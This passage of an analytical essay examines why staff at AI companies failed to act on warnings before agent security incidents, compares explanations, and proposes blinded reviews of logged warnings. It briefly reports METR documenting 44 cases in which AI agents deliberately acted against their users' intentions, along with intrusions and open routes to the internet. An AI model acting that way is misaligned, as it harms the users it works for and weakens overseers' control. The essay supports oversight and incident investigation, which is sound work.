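One possible explanation is poor routing, meaning that the people who understood the warning had no way to get it to someone with the power to act. This fits OpenAI's late May observation and the case of Richmond's metallurgists. It does not fit the June alert, because the responders had the main facts and still advised against stopping.

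One possible explanation is schedule pressure, meaning that managers understood the warning but thought the deadline mattered more. The reported reply to the two employees is the most direct evidence. OpenAI's restart two days after it found a compromised server is consistent with this explanation, but could equally reflect overconfidence in the repair.

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and oversaw safety reports for 12 major model launches. In an October 2026 essay for The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, he objects to "iterative deployment", in which the company releases a system and strengthens its safeguards when problems appear. He argues that the company rushes from one launch to the next and takes too little care with each. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that he wants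 AI companies to learn from nuclear engineers and aviation specialists, who build in enough redundancy that no single fault or human error causes a disaster. He considered staying to argue for change but found that the pace made this nearly impossible.

Robinson's account deserves weight because he saw the company from the inside and helped draft its main safety policy. It would also explain why warnings failed at several different points. But once an accident has happened, almost any ignored warning can count as proof of a bad culture. Aviation is also a mixed example, because it has the redundancy Robinson admires, yet the FAA kept a helicopter route beside a runway approach through thousands of close encounters.

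One possible explanation is that the warnings before the accident looked much like harmless ones, and competent people could not have told them apart. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, documented 44 cases at four large developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Staff at these companies had evidently seen misbehaviour many times without a break-in at another company. The similarity between warnings could excuse the June decision, but it is a poor excuse for the July restart, when staff had proof of a serious compromise, or for leaving a test unmonitored after employees had pointed out the lack of monitoring.

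Routing explains what happened at OpenAI in May, and unclear rules on when to stop probably explain much of what happened in June. The restart in July looks more like a failure to verify a repair. Pressure to release may have contributed to all three, but we can't tell how much from one exchange of emails.

### The warnings that came to nothing

A company could test these explanations against each other if it kept a record of every warning, including the harmless ones. Each entry would need the original wording, the date, who received it, what they decided and why, and what happened afterwards. The explanations predict different patterns:

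| Explanation | Pattern in the records |
|---|---|
| Poor routing | Staff acted on most serious warnings that reached someone able to stop the work, and few of the others |
| Schedule pressure | Staff dismissed similar warnings more often in the weeks before a release |
| Broken culture | Staff dismissed serious warnings even when no deadline was near, and employees gradually stopped sending them |
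| Ordinary noise | Experienced people who do not know the outcome cannot pick out the serious warnings |

The last pattern is the easiest to check. Suppose OpenAI mixed the 27 June alert with 49 others from the same months, removed all information about what happened later, and asked 20 security specialists to choose the five they would stop work for. By chance, about two of the 20 would choose the June alert. If 12 chose it, the on-call staff probably should have seen the danger. If only three did, blaming the staff would be unfair, and the company would need better monitoring instead. Specialists who had followed the news might recognise the case, so OpenAI would have to disguise the names or use a less famous alert.

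Deciding which warnings were harmless is harder. When staff act on a warning and nothing goes wrong, the record looks the same whether they prevented an accident or stopped work for nothing. The entry should include what the investigation found. A stoppage that uncovered an open route to the internet was justified even if no agent had used it yet. It would also help if whoever receives a warning recorded its apparent seriousness before anyone knew the outcome, because memories change afterwards.

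Official inquiries tend to collect records of warnings connected with an incident. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and The Next Web reports that 15 states told the company to preserve documents. Investigators will probably look for warnings connected with the intrusion, so they may learn a lot about those few but little about the others.

In a September letter to Anthropic, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not said whether anyone inside or outside it had warned of such incidents. He also asked whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, whether the company had kept network logs, and who was supposed to review them. Without those answers, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic missed a warning or never had one.

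METR may be able to find out whether serious warnings can be told from harmless ones in time. Anthropic has given it access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. The first agreement for this investigation runs for eight weeks and can be extended. Six METR staff also have office space and access to internal systems similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions.

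METR does not appear to have published its findings on the incidents yet. Its 5 November report was a separate study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

METR wants every AI company to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review the investigations of the worst ones. A log of incidents alone would leave out the most useful comparison, which is between the alerts staff acted on and those they dismissed. To make that comparison, METR could also ask for a year of dismissed alerts and examine a random sample.
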